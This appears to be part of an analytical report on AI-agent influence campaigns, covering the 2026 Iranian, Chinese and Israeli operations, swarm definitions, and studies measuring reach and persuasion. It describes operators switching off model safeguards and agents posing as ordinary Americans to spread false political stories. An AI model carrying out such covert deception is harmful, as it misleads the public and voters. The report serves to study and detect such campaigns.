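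In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run campaigns with very little human involvement (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). The operators downloaded Chinese models and in most cases switched off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted false stories about politics and coordinated their messages. The Times's sources, who were security researchers and US officials not authorized to speak publicly, called the campaigns crude.

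A reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, spread memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. Even if those were all different, real Americans, they would be about 0.03 percent of the country's adults, though a journalist who repeated a post could have spread it much further. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek news report, covers an Iranian operation that Meta disclosed in August, in which dozens of fake accounts posed as Americans on Facebook and Instagram. It may be the same campaign.

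The sources disagree about one of the Israeli campaigns. A US official said that agents working for IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts to discuss Israel's coming election. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT*, reports the response of IntelEye's co-founder. He said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. He called the project defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns. If his figures are right, about nine in ten of the accounts did not work, whereas simulated campaigns generally keep all their accounts to the end.

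IntelEye's agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Such a mix could cancel out or push two camps apart, depending on who sees which posts. The published reports don't show who saw which posts.

### Whether these campaigns were swarms

In October, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. How far the Times investigation conflicts with that judgment depends on what counts as a swarm. They list five properties of a swarm, and a campaign can have each to a greater or lesser degree.

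| Property | What it requires | What the reports on the 2026 campaigns contain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicity | several agents or personas | hundreds of agents |
| Coordination | actions organized around a shared aim | agents coordinated their messages |
| Persistence | identities, memories or roles that last | invented Americans active for months; nothing on memory |
| Adaptation | behavior that changes in response to events or reactions | Meta mentions systems that adapt content, without details |
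| Collective agency | agents that share out tasks and revise tactics | nothing specific |

They also rank AI-enabled campaigns on four levels. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people direct a set of coordinated personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The campaigns reported in the Times went beyond the second level in one respect, since agents ran the accounts with little direction. They may have reached the third, but outsiders can't check how much the agents adapted their messages and targets.

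The two accounts are therefore mostly compatible. An agent can open an account and write posts by itself while a person still chooses the target and the strategy. Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm requires only some operational autonomy, so the 2026 campaigns could qualify without being fully autonomous. The main disagreement is over how common such systems are, since Schroeder and colleagues consider fully autonomous swarms still mainly experimental, while the officials describe agents at work in state-backed operations.

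Ethiopia shows what a campaign combining people and AI might look like. Schroeder and colleagues describe a government-organized "media army", paid activists and influencers, and supporters abroad who spread the state's messages. On X and TikTok, former officials have helped spread AI-generated images, video and music promoting Ethiopian access to the Red Sea. The committed agents in such a campaign include real people with their own audiences, whereas most simulations use newly created accounts.

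The same number of accounts makes up a much larger share of a small national network. Schroeder and colleagues cite a Twitter snapshot containing 56,505 accounts identified as Malian. Adding a thousand working campaign accounts would bring the campaign's share to about 1.7 percent, and adding about 6,100 would exceed the naming game's threshold of 9.79 percent. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide, so most people would hear of the campaign indirectly, if at all. But those online include many of the journalists, officials and teachers through whom online claims reach everyone else. AI models are worse at many African languages than at English, which makes campaigns in those languages harder to automate and to detect.

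### More output, unknown effect

DiResta (2026) concludes in the review *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who used it to produce articles.

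The best evidence on output comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, the site published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This clearly benefits the operator, but readers still have to find the articles, and may not be persuaded even if they find them credible.

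In a British government study of nearly 20,000 conversations, AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies and concludes that the laboratory results don't carry over to the real world. That conclusion is too strong for covert campaigns, because hardly anyone has measured their effect on opinion. Still, it is plausible that these campaigns persuade much less than direct conversation does, as was true of the passing remarks in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

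### Who received the Russian posts in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to measure a real campaign's effect on opinion, in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts in those users' timelines. This measures potential exposure, since a user may scroll past a post or never open the app.

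About 63 percent of US users received at least one post from the Russian accounts, which would be roughly 32 million people. But 1 percent of the respondents received 70 percent of these posts, and 10 percent received 98 percent. The published totals imply an average of about 450 Russian posts per respondent over some eight months. The 15 heaviest recipients had more than 30,000 each, while the bottom 90 percent had about 10 each. IO Factory's civilians had 50 to 60 assessed exposures on average, but these could be similarly uneven, which would make the campaign very different from one that spread the same total evenly.

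Even in the last month before the election, when the Russian accounts were most active, respondents received an average of 4 posts a day from them, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who probably already favored Donald Trump.

The study also shows why the number of accounts is a poor measure of a campaign's reach. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the Russian posts that respondents received. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposures to foreign campaigns came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed.

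Eady and colleagues then compared each respondent's exposure with changes in their views on eight issues, their perceived distance between the two candidates, and their vote. They found no meaningful relationship. They ruled out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 measures of issue positions and perceived distance between the candidates. The estimated change in the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points (90 percent interval −1.15 to 0.78).

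These results make a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues found, would have been too small to detect, and a shift of a few tenths of a point can decide the result in a close state. The estimates also depend mainly on the minority of people who were heavily exposed. Eady and colleagues warn that the relationship could be different if other people had received the posts, and they didn't study other platforms or hacked material.

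### Changing the subject

A campaign may aim for attention instead of belief. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them. The researchers followed 11 false stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewelry.

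Before each story appeared, almost no posts about Zelenskyy on X contained its keywords. In the first week, 7.6 percent did, which would be about 40,000 of the roughly 525,000 posts about him in a typical week. A week later, the share fell to about 1 percent. The share of posts accusing Zelenskyy of corruption, as labeled by a language model, rose from 10 to 17 percent for one week. Over the 18 months, the 11 stories would have raised the average share of such posts by only about one percentage point.

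Storm-1516 spread its stories with very few accounts of its own. A French government agency that examined 77 of them found no widespread use of bots. Most of the posts came from people who weren't working for the campaign, so a model in which influence depends on the campaign share would capture almost none of its influence.

The study didn't measure belief. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing what they think, because politicians may mistake one for the other. That is plausible, but neither the study nor the interview shows that a policy changed as a result.

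### What investigators can count

In 2023, Yang and Menczer analyzed a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting dubious cryptocurrency and news sites. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that programs designed to recognize AI-written text couldn't tell these accounts from human ones. Investigators could detect them by their patterns of coordination, such as replying to and retweeting one another, so accounts that avoided one another would have been harder to find.

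In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, trained programs to flag them, and then looked for clusters of flagged posts by user, time and topic. The method recovered the planted campaigns. Grimme also applied it to data from the 2024 US election and found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity.

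The planted campaigns are the stronger test because Grimme knew which messages were artificial, whereas nobody knows which posts in the election data were written by AI. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 posts are AI-written, and a program detects 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of human posts. It flags 90 AI posts and 495 human ones, so only about 15 percent of the flagged posts are AI-written. Looking for clusters helps if the errors are scattered, but not if the program repeatedly flags the same people because of how they write. Even a correct flag may only mean that someone used a chatbot to polish a post.

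The table sets the figures for real campaigns beside two simulated ones.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts | Reach or volume | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO Factory (simulated) | 1,000, about 9% of agents | 50 to 60 assessed exposures per civilian | 1.3 to 3.4% of the scale |
| Capture the Narrative (simulated) | up to 40 per team | about 60% of all posts | 1.7% of the vote, from one rerun |
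| Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 | share of users not reported | at least one post to 63% of US users | none detected |
| Storm-1516, 2023–2024 | paid influencers, number unknown | 7.6% of posts about Zelenskyy in a story's first week | not measured |
| Iranian agents, 2026 | number not reported | nearly 80,000 followers | not measured |
| IntelEye, 2026 | about 1,000 working accounts | not reported | not measured |

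The campaign share is not known for any real campaign in the table, but on a whole platform it would usually be tiny. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts, which would be 0.04 percent of a platform with 500 million users. A campaign's share of what a person reads is more informative. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the Russian accounts supplied about 3 percent of the posts that respondents received from those accounts, national news media and politicians combined. In a typical week that month, most respondents received no posts from the Russian accounts.

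### Why observation rarely identifies persuasion

Researchers studying a real campaign lack a simulation's matched baseline and can only compare people who happened to receive more or fewer of its posts. Suppose that during 2016, strong Republicans would have moved 4 points toward Trump without any Russian posts, and everyone else 1 point. Because strong Republicans received most of the posts, a simple comparison could overstate the posts' effect by up to 3 points. Eady and colleagues reduced this problem by following the same people over time, but they stress that they can't confidently call their estimates causal.

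People who never saw a campaign's posts may hear its message from others, which creates the opposite error. If a campaign moves the people it reaches by 3 points, and their conversations move everyone else by 2, the difference between the two groups is only 1 point. Warren and colleagues argue that studies like Eady's could therefore substantially understate a campaign's influence. This objection has some merit, but Eady and colleagues counted retweets as exposure, so they missed only people who heard the claims in someone else's words or away from Twitter.

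It is easier to show that a campaign drew attention to a story than that it changed people's beliefs. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti together before Storm-1516 did, so the campaign is the obvious explanation for the sudden increase in mentions. But opinions of Zelenskyy change for many reasons, including events in the war and what American politicians say. Warren and colleagues note that support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans over two years, but they don't claim that the false stories caused the decline.

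Operators' own assessments are unreliable, since a contractor has reason to exaggerate its success to clients and play it down to investigators. Known campaigns may also be unrepresentative, because the clumsiest ones are presumably the easiest to catch.

A platform that discovers a campaign could measure its direct effect better by hiding the posts from a random half of users for a few weeks, then surveying both halves before removing the accounts. To include the effect of what people pass on to one another, it would have to hide the posts from whole communities chosen at random. Either way, the platform would knowingly leave some users exposed to a covert campaign, which raises much the same ethical problem as the secret experiment on Reddit.
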